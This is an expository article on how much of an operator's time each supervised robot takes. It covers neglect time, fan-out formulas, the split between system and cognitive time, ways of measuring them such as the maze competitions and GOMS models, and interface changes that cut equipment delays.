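# Interaction time in supervising robots: system time, cognitive time and which of them limits the operator

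## What interaction time consists of

In supervisory control, a person sets goals or makes corrections from time to time, and the machine acts on its own in between. It lies between direct piloting, where the operator steers continuously, and full autonomy, where nobody steers. Search-and-rescue robots, inspection drones and unmanned military aircraft can all work this way. Since each machine needs its operator only now and then, one person can supervise several, and a good deal of research is about how many.

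The number of robots one person can run depends largely on interaction time, the time an operator spends on one robot to bring it back to acceptable performance. Part of this is system time, such as waiting for a video feed to load or entering a command. The rest is cognitive time, which the operator spends noticing that a robot needs help, understanding its situation and deciding what it should do. Faster links and better controls will let one person run more robots if system time is the larger part, but will help only a little if cognitive time is. Cognitive time may become the limit as robots grow more autonomous, because they need fewer commands but the situations that still need a person are harder.

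In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a three-dimensional model of a building site in a mixed-reality headset and had them supervise up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots kept a good grasp of what was happening with five to ten drones, but beyond that they drifted into reacting to alerts. An exploratory study of six pilots can't fix the limit precisely, but there clearly was one. Xu and colleagues still cite a measure of scalability that researchers at Brigham Young University worked out more than twenty years ago.

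### The cycle of attention and neglect

A robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and eventually falls after the operator turns to something else. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe this cycle with two curves, one for the rise under attention and one for the decline under neglect. The decline is nearly vertical for a robot steered by joystick. For a fully autonomous robot the line is flat, though in their sketch it is lower than the level a robot with a human driver can reach. Most supervised robots fall somewhere between. In an experiment with 40 students and simulated robots in mazes, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots that students steered by joystick or directed one intersection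 at a time had dropped to zero or close to it.

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave the robot alone before its declining performance falls below the lowest level the task can tolerate. It depends on the task and the environment as well as the robot, so a stricter threshold or a more cluttered environment shortens it. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) points out that slowing the robot down lengthens neglect time, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. This is no gain if the job is to arrive quickly.

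Definitions of interaction time (IT) differ slightly. Crandall and colleagues count the time an operator needs to bring a robot to peak performance. In their study of unmanned aircraft, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) count only the time needed to reach an acceptable level. The lower standard suits a supervisor of several robots, who has little reason to stay with one that is already doing well enough.

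When the operator turns back to a robot, its performance takes time to start improving. It may even keep falling during what Crandall and colleagues call the switching interval, while the operator finds out what state the robot is in. On their account, the operator therefore has to return a little before the robot reaches the threshold. Cummings and Mitchell start the interaction later, once performance has dropped too low, for instance after an aircraft has lost an engine or a sensor. This difference affects the arithmetic below.

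Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) introduces another quantity, activity time (AT), which is the time a robot works effectively after a command, until it stops making progress or receives a new command, whether or not anyone is watching. In their example, a simple robot travels a set distance in a set direction. An operator who distrusts the robot's distance meter may watch the whole leg to make sure it doesn't overshoot. All of that time counts as activity time, even though the operator never neglects the robot.

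### From attention demand to fan-out

One full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the operator is busy with the robot for IT of it. The fraction of the operator's time that the robot takes up is what Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

A robot that takes a third of someone's attention leaves room for two more like it. The number of robots that one operator can keep working effectively at once, the fan-out (FO), is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

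FO = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

Crandall and colleagues reach the same formula by asking how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If three fit, the operator can leave the first robot, visit three others in turn and return to the first just as its neglect time runs out, which makes four robots. The ratio NT / IT counts the other robots, and the 1 counts the first. If the ratio is not a whole number, the time left over is too short to serve another robot.

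When an operator drives a robot with a joystick, neglect time is close to zero, so attention demand and fan-out both approach 1. A robot that rarely needs its operator has a tiny attention demand and a large fan-out. *Plan or not* (2014) reports fan-outs from a simulated rescue task in which participants also solved puzzles: 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Inverting these figures gives attention demands of about 43 and 60 percent. By these figures, an operator could supervise two of the planning robots but only one of the others.

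Halving IT and doubling NT have the same effect on fan-out, since both double the ratio of NT to IT. But changing one can also change the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might reason through a lot of work unaided, which would give it an excellent neglect time, but its operator might need so long to write the orders that attention demand would rise.

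The formula gives an upper bound for identical robots with independent tasks. Cummings and Mitchell say it fits a perfect system, which responds instantly and whose operator causes no delays. IT can include delays that the operator sits through, but the formula has no term for the time a robot waits for help while its operator is busy elsewhere, and this waiting lowers the number of robots one person can actually supervise. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, treats fan-out as only a guideline for designers, which seems about right for a ratio of two averages.

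### Whether the robot works during the interaction

Olsen and Wood write the equation with activity time instead:

FO = AT / IT

They connect the two kinds of time through the overlap O, the share of the interaction in which the robot keeps working:

AT = O × IT + NT

Dividing by IT gives FO = O + NT / IT. This matches the earlier formula, 1 + NT / IT, only when O = 1, which means the robot works throughout the interaction. The 1 stands for the robot the operator is interacting with, which should be counted as a working robot only if it is working during that time.

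Cars and factory robots are the two extremes. A car moves nearly all the time that the driver steers, so O is about 1, but nobody can neglect it for long, so NT is very small. AT is therefore barely longer than IT, and fan-out is about one, which fits the fact that people do not drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing during setup, so O is 0, and then it runs for days or months after perhaps a day of setup. If it runs for 60 days after one day of setup, the activity-time equation gives a fan-out of 60 and the other formula gives 61. Both describe a technician who looks after 61 robots, with 60 running on any given day and one idle for setup.

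The two versions never differ by more than one robot, which matters a lot to an operator who can manage only two or three but hardly matters for the factory. The right value of O depends on when the interaction begins. If the operator returns before the robot reaches its threshold, as in the cycle that Crandall and colleagues describe, a value near 1 is reasonable. If the operator returns only after a breakdown, O may be closer to 0.

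Researchers still use the activity-time version, sometimes without naming it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports a single robot's running time and human intervention time on each of four manipulation tasks. To estimate one operator's load, it divides intervention time by running time and multiplies by the number of robots. The test-tube task took 1,365 seconds of running and 42 seconds of intervention, so ten robots would fill 30.8 percent of the operator's time. A load of 100 percent would correspond to about 32 robots, but this is a ceiling rather than a staffing plan, because the estimate comes from one robot and, as the paper warns, an average does not limit how many alerts arrive together.

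### The four components

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time (IT) into at least four components, and Olsen and Wood give nearly the same list under slightly different names.

- **Choosing a robot.** The operator reviews the robots and decides which needs attention next.
- **Acquiring its context.** The operator works out where the chosen robot is, what it was trying to do and what has gone wrong. A forward-facing camera shows only what lies ahead, so the operator has to remember or look up what is beside and behind the robot.
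- **Planning.** The operator decides what the robot should do. The effort depends on the difficulty of the task and on how well the operator understands and trusts the robot, and very little on the number of other robots.
- **Expressing the command.** The operator turns the plan into inputs that the interface accepts, and enters them.

In Cummings and Mitchell's shorter version of the same sequence, the operator identifies the problem, solves it, and communicates the solution with some kind of feedback. They have no separate step for choosing a robot. That step is easy to overlook when thinking in terms of desktop software, where Olsen and Wood remark that people mostly just solve the problem and enter the command.

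Choosing a robot and acquiring context both take longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more robots to review and more different situations to take in. IT therefore depends partly on fan-out, which designers use IT to calculate. IT measured with two robots will probably be too low for an operator with ten.

### System time and cognitive time

The four components follow the order of the work, but a division into two is more useful for anyone who wants to shorten it, because it shows what the time is spent on. System time is the part of IT that the operator spends waiting for the equipment or operating it: loading a feed, changing windows, entering a command, waiting for the link. Cognitive time is the part spent noticing, choosing, understanding, deciding and working out how to communicate the decision to the robot. The two terms label a contrast that Olsen and Goodrich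 draw between physical and cognitive effort, except that system time also includes waiting, which takes time but hardly any effort.

Cognitive time is roughly the part of an interaction that would remain if the equipment responded instantly and inputs took no time to enter. The rest is system time.

Choosing a robot and planning are then almost wholly cognitive. Acquiring context is mostly cognitive too, but it often begins with a wait. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes such waits in a competition in underground exploration. After picking a new robot, the winning team's human supervisor often had to request its map or sensor data, wait for the data to arrive over a wireless link that several robots shared, and only then decide where to send the robot. This could take up to several seconds per robot. The paper calls this context switching, the same term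 Olsen and Wood use for the mental work of recovering a robot's situation. The remedies for a slow link have little in common with those for slow recollection.

Expression involves both cognitive time and system time. Harutyunyan, Manohar and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Telepresence in Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as the user's ability to determine an input and to communicate it. Determining the input takes cognitive time. For example, an operator who wants the robot to go around a fallen beam must work out which waypoints will produce that path. Placing and sending the waypoints takes system time.

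An equipment delay counts as system time only if it keeps the operator from attending to something else. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, the answer to a request to postpone a target's deadline always took five seconds. The wait blocked only further requests of the same kind, so the operator could presumably turn to another aircraft in the meantime. The delay would then hold up the first aircraft without adding five seconds to IT.

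Olsen and Goodrich hold that cognitive effort dominates interaction time in most scenarios, and that even when an operator expresses a command, translating the plan into input takes more effort than the physical act. Olsen and Wood call command expression a minor part of interaction time when there are several robots. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who had watched many operators at work, but they are not timings. Both papers say that most of an interaction happens in the operator's head, where an observer cannot tell when it starts or stops.

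### A worked interaction

In this invented example, an operator supervises several identical ground robots searching a warehouse. One robot is near its last waypoint, and a fallen shelf blocks the next aisle. The robot keeps searching while the operator deals with it.

| Step | Component | Time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the robot and choosing it | Choosing a robot | 4 s | Cognitive |
| Loading its video feed | Acquiring context | 3 s | System |
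| Understanding its situation | Acquiring context | 8 s | Cognitive |
| Deciding on a new route and how to specify it | Planning, expression | 6 s | Cognitive |
| Entering the waypoints | Expression | 5 s | System |
| Link delay and confirmation | Expression | 2 s | System |

Interaction time is 28 seconds, with 10 seconds of system time and 18 of cognitive time. If the robot can then work alone for 140 seconds (its neglect time), attention demand is 28 / 168, or one sixth, and fan-out is 1 + 140 / 28 = 6. The operator visits five other robots for 28 seconds each and returns to the first exactly as its neglect time ends. If each robot stood still during its interaction, the operator could still serve six robots, but only five would be working at any moment.

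The example also depends on the steps happening one after another. If the operator recalls the robot's last position while the feed loads, cognitive time overlaps with system time, and the two add up to more than 28 seconds. A faster feed would then save less than the three seconds in the table, because the operator would still have some of the thinking to do after the picture appeared.

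## Measuring interaction time

An operator who stares at a map for ten seconds may be planning a robot's route or daydreaming, and Olsen and Goodrich remark that nobody can tell which without a "mind probe". Clicks and keystrokes are easy to time, but they cover only the last part of an interaction. Researchers have therefore mostly inferred interaction time from what they can observe: how long a robot works after a command, how many robots one person keeps running, and how much time the operator has left for other work.

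### Working back from fan-out

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The averages were too long to fit the fan-out equation because, as videotapes showed, users redirected robots they saw heading into dead ends well before the robots stopped. Users also set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with its user's attention.

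They switched to activity time, which they average over all the commands in a session. It is easy to log if the software can distinguish progress from motion. In their simulation, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so the software could count any motion as progress. A more sophisticated robot may have to back away from its goal to get around an obstacle, or may go in circles, so measuring its activity time requires a better test of progress.

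The most direct way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team's performance plateaus. If the plateau could be anywhere from 4 to 12 robots, researchers need many runs at each team size, and a realistic run takes between twenty minutes and several hours. A quicker method is to give the operator more robots than anyone could use, count at regular intervals how many are working, and average the counts. The surplus robots add some mental load, though Olsen and Wood think this won't spoil a comparison between interfaces.

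Solving either version of the fan-out equation then gives an estimate of interaction time:

IE = AT / FO, or IE = NT / (FO − 1)

IE stands for interaction effort. Olsen and Wood avoid calling it a time because their values for AT and FO are estimates. They treat IE as a number without units, useful for comparing interfaces.

The two formulas can give different answers. In the warehouse example, where each robot keeps working during its interaction, AT is 168 seconds and six robots are active, so both formulas give 28 seconds (168 / 6 and 140 / 5). If each robot stands still during its interaction, AT is 140 seconds and only five robots are active at any moment. The activity-time formula still gives 28 seconds, but the other gives 35 (140 / 4). This is one reason why values of IE obtained in different ways are not directly comparable, as Olsen and Goodrich warn.

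Both formulas also assume that the operator limits the team. Suppose the warehouse has only enough work for four robots. The operator is then idle for a third of the time, and AT / FO is 168 / 4, or 42 seconds, although an interaction still takes 28 seconds. Olsen and Wood encountered this problem early on and call it task saturation.

### The four maze competitions

Olsen and Wood tested their equation on simulated robots in mazes. Operators had to get a robot to every target as quickly as possible, and most of the maze stayed dark until a robot visited it. Each robot's goal was shown as a small square, which the operator dragged to where the robot should go.

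The robots differed only in how they handled obstacles. The "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as it could find a move that brought it closer to the goal, so dead ends trapped it. The "plan" robot sensed every obstacle within a certain radius and computed a shortest path through them, which got it out of small dead ends but not large ones. Olsen and Wood reasoned that interaction effort (IE) should be the same for all three robots because they shared an interface, even if their activity times varied widely.

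In the first trials, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, and some of the students waited for the session to end so they could collect their pay. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots around the edge of the maze and turned the sessions into races, with eight people at identical workstations and cash prizes for the top three in each race. After these changes, fan-out was much higher and more uniform.

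In the first competition, the eight participants ran eight races each, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types, 64 in all. They had 18 robots and 10 targets, and the obstacle density was 35 percent. The second competition lowered the density to 22 percent. The third returned to 35 percent but cut the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600, so the maze no longer fitted on the screen and operators had to scroll.

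| Competition | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 35% obstacles | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| | Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| | Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 2: 22% obstacles | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| | Bounce | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| | Plan | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |
| 3: small display | Simple | not given | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| | Bounce | not given | 2.47 | 3.47 |
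| | Plan | not given | 3.97 | 3.63 |

Olsen and Wood give no unit for activity time, but it is presumably seconds. Their values for interaction effort (IE) differ slightly from activity time divided by fan-out, probably because they averaged the ratios of individual runs.

In the first competition, fan-out and activity time both more than tripled between the simple and the plan robots, while interaction effort (IE) varied by no more than about 10 percent. The differences in IE between the three types were not significant in an analysis of variance. With fewer obstacles, the plan robots worked much longer after each command, and fan-out rose to 9.09. IE varied more, from 2.69 to 3.38, but the differences were again not significant.

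The small display raised IE by 46 percent for the simple robots, 25 percent for the bounce robots and 26 percent for the plan robots. A worse interface should raise IE, so it is encouraging that all three increased. The size of the effect is less certain. Olsen and Wood report no significance test between the two displays, and a 25 percent rise is about the size of the gap between the bounce and plan robots in the second competition, which they did not count as a real difference. For the plan robots, multiplying IE by fan-out gives an activity time of about 14, much as on the large display. So it seems that scrolling took more of the operators' time without changing how long these robots worked after a command.

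For the fourth competition, Olsen and Wood used the mazes and display of the first and varied the robots' speed.

| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
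| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

As expected, activity time and fan-out fell as speed rose. For the bounce robots, IE fell too, by more than a quarter. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the shrinking number of active robots, which left operators with fewer robots to monitor and fewer situations to recall. That is plausible, but it makes the first competition harder to explain, because fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11 there without a rise in IE. Perhaps the cleverer robots saved their operators some planning, as Olsen and Wood believe, and this offset the extra monitoring. If so, IE stayed nearly constant because two changes cancelled out, which matters for any forecast of how more autonomy will affect operators.

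The equation does worst when fan-out is close to 1. In the third competition, the simple robots had the highest IE, with a fan-out of 1.12. In the fourth, the fastest simple robots had the highest IE, and their operators could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Olsen and Wood watched people use the simple robots on the small display and saw them enter one command after another for a single robot, with very little planning. This is a different job from moving between five robots, and there is no reason one interaction time should fit both.

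### How far the validation is circular

Olsen and Wood compute IE from the equation they want to test, so IE can never contradict it. Some arithmetic shows what they were measuring. Suppose an operator gives N commands in a session of length T, and each command keeps a robot active for AT on average. The robots' active time adds up to N × AT, so the average number of active robots is

FO = N × AT / T

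and therefore

AT / FO = T / N

T / N is the average time between commands. Apart from small effects at the start and end of a session, this holds for any operator, even one who drags goals around at random. In the competitions, people gave a command about every three seconds, whichever type of robot they had.

The pace of commands stayed steady, although people with plan robots might have thought longer about each command or slowed down because the robots were doing well enough without them. One would expect a steady pace if interactions take a roughly fixed time and the operator is always busy with one, but it doesn't prove that the operator was always busy. The time between commands includes any idle time, which is why the unmotivated students were such a problem. IE can also be shorter than a visit to a robot, because an operator who drags a goal twice during one visit has given two commands.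 The competitions support IE as a rough way to compare interfaces when people are working hard and fan-out is well above 1. Testing the fan-out equation itself would require measuring interaction time independently.

### Giving the operator other work

If a robot takes up less of an operator's attention, the operator can do more of something else. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic or sorting objects, to find out how much time the robot leaves free. The free share of the operator's time, FT, is whatever attention demand does not take up:

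FT = 1 − IT / (IT + NT) = NT / (IT + NT)

Solving for IT gives

IT = NT(1 − FT) / FT

In the warehouse example, one robot takes 28 of every 168 seconds, so FT is 5/6. With a neglect time of 140 seconds, the formula gives 140 × (1/6) / (5/6) = 28 seconds, which matches the time the robot takes in the example.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in FT. If the operator daydreams a little and the measured FT is 0.80 instead of 0.83, the estimate rises from 28 to 35 seconds. The error gets worse for robots that need very little attention, because the formula then depends on a small difference between FT and 1.

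FT is also hard to observe. Researchers measure a score on the secondary task instead, and Olsen and Goodrich substitute that score for FT in the formula and also call the result IE. This makes sense only if the score is a fraction, such as the number of sums a person solves per minute divided by the number the same person solves per minute with no robot to look after.

Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, measured time instead of a score. Four people drove a real robot around one floor of a university building with a joystick while solving two-digit arithmetic problems on the same screen. They drove it once with direct control and once with shared control, in which the robot also used its sonar to steer away from obstacles. Crandall counted the time that an unanswered problem was on the screen as time spent neglecting the robot. This came to 57 percent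 with shared control and 38 percent with direct control. When seven people did the same in a simulator, the difference was smaller, 72 against 64 percent.

Free time can be misleading on its own. One of the four drivers neglected the robot for 63 and 62 percent of the time under the two schemes, but drove at 86 percent of the best possible pace with shared control and only 60 percent with direct control. Shared control, the easier scheme, improved the driving with little effect on free time. A comparison of free time is only fair if the robot does equally well in both conditions.

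The drivers could not have left the robot alone for 57 percent of the drive. They kept their right hand on the joystick while they clicked on answers with their left, so some of the time that Crandall counted as neglect must have been driving. Putting 57 percent into the formulas would give a fan-out of 2.3, even though the robot needs continuous steering. The drivers did have free time, but in intervals too short to operate a second robot.

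### Timing the interaction itself

In a study of three ways of directing a robot, Crandall and colleagues used secondary tasks to control how long 40 students neglected each robot. The student worked with a robot for as long as seemed necessary and then clicked a button. The computer picked a random neglect time, from 5 to 30 seconds for robots that took directions one intersection at a time and from 10 to 60 seconds for robots that followed waypoints. Until that time had passed, the student had to look after a second robot or do arithmetic. Each student did three ten-minute sessions, 120 in total: 15 with joystick control, 48 with directions at intersections and 57 with waypoints. The sessions used 20 simulated mazes, and training used another.

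This measures interaction time directly, from the moment the robot appears to the click that dismisses it. The researchers also measured the robot's performance at each instant by dividing the speed at which it was getting closer to its goal by its top speed of 30 inches per second. From this they drew curves of performance under attention and under neglect. Getting a single pair of values for NT and IT requires choosing a performance threshold first. NT is then the neglect time that the threshold allows, and IT is the average time students spent on robots they had neglected for that long.

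Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, report that joystick control brought a robot to its best performance within a few seconds, while the other two control schemes took about ten seconds longer. When students gave the robot directions at intersections, Crandall found that its performance after four or five seconds of attention was nearly the same whether the student had been away for 10, 20 or 30 seconds. He concluded that people relied on the display rather than memory to catch up. Interactions took longer in more complicated mazes, where the robots carried out their orders badly and students stayed to watch them. Some of the measured interaction time is therefore supervision that a more trustworthy robot would not need.

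The measured time leaves out noticing that a robot needs help and choosing between robots, because the computer decided which robot the students handled next. The joystick sessions are a special case because the computer also ended each interaction after about ten seconds. Otherwise, students would have had little reason to let go of a robot that stopped working as soon as they stopped controlling it. The method also needs a lot of people, and Crandall and Goodrich call such studies very time-consuming and sometimes impractical.

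Crandall and colleagues repeated the procedure with a real robot in a condemned building, using boxes as obstacles. Eight students who had driven the robot before took part, with the video game Tetris as the secondary task. In the simulator, waypoints had been the better scheme in almost every respect. In the building, the robot's peak performance was higher with directions at intersections, mainly because its position estimate was imprecise and a waypoint on the map did not always match the right spot on the floor. Performance still declined less under neglect with waypoints. A designer can use the same procedure on a real robot but should measure the values again.

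### Predicting a team from single robots

In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) tested such measurements by using them to predict how quickly one person with three robots would find nine goals. The measurements came from 13 people working with two kinds of simulated robot, one that took directions at intersections and one that found its own way to a marker on the map.

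Choosing a threshold for each robot fixes its neglect time, interaction time and average performance. A team is feasible if its robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1, so an operator can supervise three robots that each take 30 percent of the operator's time, but not three that each take 40 percent. The predicted performance is the best that any feasible combination can reach. The researchers converted it into seconds using the robots' top speed and the average distance they had to cover.

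A separate group of people (23 according to the 2003 paper, 24 according to the 2005 one) then ran the teams in all four possible mixtures of the two kinds of robot, at three levels of difficulty. In the easier mazes, the predicted and actual times agreed closely. In difficult mazes, teams with two or three of the robots that needed directions finished much faster than predicted. Their operators reduced their workload by stationing the robots in different parts of the maze and waiting for a goal to turn up near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, but the calculation assumes that every robot has its own independent task.

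Even so, the predictions put the mixtures in almost the right order, which is what a designer needs to choose between them. This is better evidence than a constant IE, since the predictions and the results came from different groups of people and could have disagreed. It is still an imprecise check on interaction time, because the prediction also depends on neglect time and average performance, so errors could offset each other, and because there were only 9 to 15 runs for each mixture and level of difficulty. The operators in the second group also had to choose which robot to attend to, which the measurements had left out. The predictions held up in the easier mazes, which suggests that choosing among three robots takes little time, though choosing among ten may well take longer.

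### Separating system time from cognitive time

None of these methods shows whether an operator spent an interaction thinking or waiting for the equipment. The cheapest way to find out is to log events with their times. Crandall and Goodrich recorded mouse clicks, joystick movements and the state of the robot, though they used the records to compute performance curves. To split up an interaction, the log also needs the moment when each picture appears on the screen and when each command reaches the robot. For the warehouse example it would look like this:

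| Time | Event | Time since last event | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Previous robot confirms its command | – | – |
| 4 s | Operator selects the robot | 4 s | Cognitive |
| 7 s | Video appears | 3 s | System |
| 21 s | Operator starts placing waypoints | 14 s | Cognitive |
| 26 s | Operator sends the route | 5 s | System |
| 28 s | Robot confirms | 2 s | System |

The totals of 10 seconds of system time and 18 of cognitive time are right because the example has no overlaps or pauses. Real interactions have both, so the analyst will count as system time any thinking done while the video loads, or during a pause halfway through the waypoints to reconsider the route. Any idle time between the video and the first waypoint will count as cognitive time. The analyst also cannot tell from the log how much of those 14 seconds the operator spent understanding the situation and how much planning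 the route. The logged time includes the final link delay even if the operator has already turned to the next robot.

Performance curves can mislead in a similar way. Crandall and colleagues estimate the time an operator needs to switch to a robot from how long performance takes to start rising, and they caution that this may be inaccurate. Performance can rise only after the operator has understood the problem and entered a command and the link has delivered it, so a delay in the link would look like slowness in the operator.

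A scripted run removes most of the thinking from an interaction, so the time it takes is roughly the system time. The experimenter tells the operator beforehand which robot to select, what is wrong with it and where to put the waypoints, and the operator carries out these instructions. Subtracting the scripted time from the time of a normal interaction leaves the cognitive time. Keystroke-level models can predict the manual part without a run, but as Olsen and Wood point out, measurements of this kind cover only the expression of the command.

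Subtraction misses any thinking that the operator does during a wait. If the warehouse operator does two of the 18 seconds of thinking while the video loads, the interaction takes 26 seconds and the scripted run 10, so subtraction gives 16 seconds of thinking instead of 18. To measure the overlap, an experimenter could make the video take three seconds longer to load. If the interaction also becomes three seconds longer, the operator is only waiting during the extra delay. If it grows by less, the operator is using some of the delay to think. Rehearsal also causes error, because people who know exactly what to click will probably click faster than they do in normal work, and some of their ordinary handling time will then be counted as thinking.

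When the log records no activity, eye tracking can show whether the operator was looking at the robot, at a different robot or out of the window, but not what the operator was thinking. An operator looking at a loading symbol may be planning the next move, and one looking at the map may have stopped taking it in. Olsen and Goodrich mention experiments in which gaze patterns differed clearly between behavioural states, but add that eye trackers are hard to use in many of the places where robots are useful.

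Researchers can also go through the work step by step and ask what the operator has to find, understand and decide at each point. Yu, Jiamsanguanwong and Soh did this in *Toward Intuitive Interaction* for two mixed-reality headset interfaces for controlling several robots in an emergency scenario, one with a grid menu and the other with pop-ups placed in the scene. They found inefficient visual search and objects that blocked the view, problems that completion times, error rates and workload questionnaires often miss. This method identifies where the difficulties are but does not measure how long they take. It may also miss steps that experienced operators do without noticing.

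Visual search is cognitive time by definition, even when a bad layout causes it, because the operator would still have to look for the button if the equipment responded instantly. In an event log, the search falls in the gap before the click, so the analyst counts it correctly. In a scripted run, the operator knows which button to press but may still have to find it, and that search is counted as system time. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same interface. Letting operators practise the scripted run until they no longer have to search removes the discrepancy, and the time they save through practice is an estimate of how much the layout slows a newcomer.

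## Reducing system time

In the warehouse example, perfect equipment would cut the interaction from 28 seconds to 18 if the operator's thinking took no longer. It may well take longer, because most fixes for slow equipment also change what the operator has to read or work out.

### Estimating the gain with a GOMS model

A designer can use a GOMS model to estimate how much time a change would save before building it. GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. An "operator" here is an elementary step, such as pressing a key, not a person. A method is a sequence of steps that achieves a goal, and selection rules determine which method is used. Each step has a standard time, so adding up these times gives a time for the whole method.

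Drury, Scholtz and Kieras (2007), in *The Potential for Modeling Human-Robot Interaction with GOMS*, adapted GOMS to robots. They kept the usual steps and added two, one for driving the robot and one for understanding a complex display.

| Step | Time | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key | 0.28 s | System |
| Press a button already under the finger | 0.1 s | System |
| Point to a target on the screen | 1.1 s | System |
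| Move a hand to the keyboard or joystick | 0.4 s | System |
| Wait for the equipment | varies | System |
| Drive the robot one foot | 1 s | System |
| Do a routine mental step, such as finding an icon | 1.35 s | Cognitive |
| Understand a complex display | 2 s | Cognitive |

The two-second estimate for understanding a display comes from watching search-and-rescue operators. Drury and colleagues call it crude and say the time varied substantially between people. A GOMS model assumes that people make no mistakes, and it can't predict how often they will need a method. It also can't show which of two displays is easier to read unless someone has timed people reading them.

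Kaber and two colleagues checked GOMS predictions against real driving in a chapter of *Mixed Reality and Human-Robot Interaction*, edited by Wang (2011). Three people steered a small rover along a marked path using the image from its camera and took 1.73 minutes on average. A model that corrected the rover's course every few centimetres took 16 to 20 minutes. A second model picked a point about 20 centimetres ahead and drove straight for it, as the people seemed to do. It took between 3.4 and 4.6 minutes, depending on how close it had to come to each point.

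So even the best model predicted times about twice as long as the drivers took, mainly because the drivers watched and steered at the same time, while the model treated these as consecutive steps. A GOMS model is safer for comparing two designs than for predicting a time, since many of its errors affect both designs alike. But the comparison will be biased against a design whose main advantage is that the operator can do two things at once.

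### Loading and changing views

Software can predict which video feed the operator will want next and load it early, for instance by opening the feed of the robot closest to its last waypoint. In the warehouse, a correct prediction saves up to three seconds, or less if the operator was using the wait to think. A wrong one wastes bandwidth. If several robots share a link, as in the underground competition, preloading could also slow down the feed the operator is watching.

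Showing the last stored picture while the live one loads needs no extra bandwidth. The operator may plan a route from an old picture, though, so the display should show the picture's age. Another option is to send fewer pictures per second. *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a review of experiments, describes a study in which people could trade sharpness against frame rate and mostly chose sharp pictures at a low rate.

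Changing views takes time even if each view appears instantly. Drury and colleagues compared two interfaces for the same model of search-and-rescue robot. Interface A showed the ordinary video and an infrared picture in the same window, so the operator had to tap a button to see the infrared and another to go back. Interface B had a carbon dioxide meter next to the video, with a line marking the level that suggests a living person. The GOMS model gives these times for one check:

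| Step | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the video | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Switch to infrared | 1.1 s | – |
| Recall which colour means body heat | 1.35 s | – |
| Read the second sensor | 2.0 s | 1.35 s |
| Decide whether there is a victim | 1.35 s | 1.35 s |
| Switch back to video | 1.1 s | – |
| Total | 8.9 s | 4.7 s |

Interface B is 4.2 seconds faster, but only 2.2 seconds of this is system time. The other two seconds are saved because the operator compares a level with a line instead of recalling the colour code and interpreting a whole picture. Part of that saving comes from the sensors rather than the interfaces, since a heat picture is harder to read than a meter whatever the screen layout. Drury and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration and did not time anyone doing the check.

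The 2.2 seconds of switching are still a useful target. Drury and colleagues mention an experimental interface that removes the switching by laying the infrared picture over the video. If the combined picture takes one second longer to read than the two separate pictures together, the operator gains 1.2 seconds, but if it takes three seconds longer, the operator loses 0.8 seconds compared with using the buttons.

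A recent experiment found no clear time saving from showing all the camera views at once. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors* (Ramos, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), people steered a robot arm fitted with a hot wire to cut a small rectangular profile out of styrofoam. They watched the work through three cameras and a virtual model of the robot. One group of 13 made three cuts with each of two layouts. One layout showed a single camera view, which they changed by clicking on a camera in the virtual model. The other showed all three views, with the active one in the centre.

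People tended to take longer with the single view, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did report more frustration with it, by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The test could easily have missed a small time saving. Cuts took 4.7 minutes on average across the whole study, there was no time limit, and Ramos and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 35 people to detect even a large effect reliably. Participants also steered one robot continuously, and a supervisor who changes views every half minute has more to gain.

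### Scrolling and managing windows

When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that operators had to scroll, interaction effort rose by at least a quarter. A bigger screen would reduce scrolling, if the operator has room for one. On a small screen, the map can centre itself on the selected robot. This saves scrolling but hides the other robots, so the operator also needs a small overview map, which takes space from the main one.

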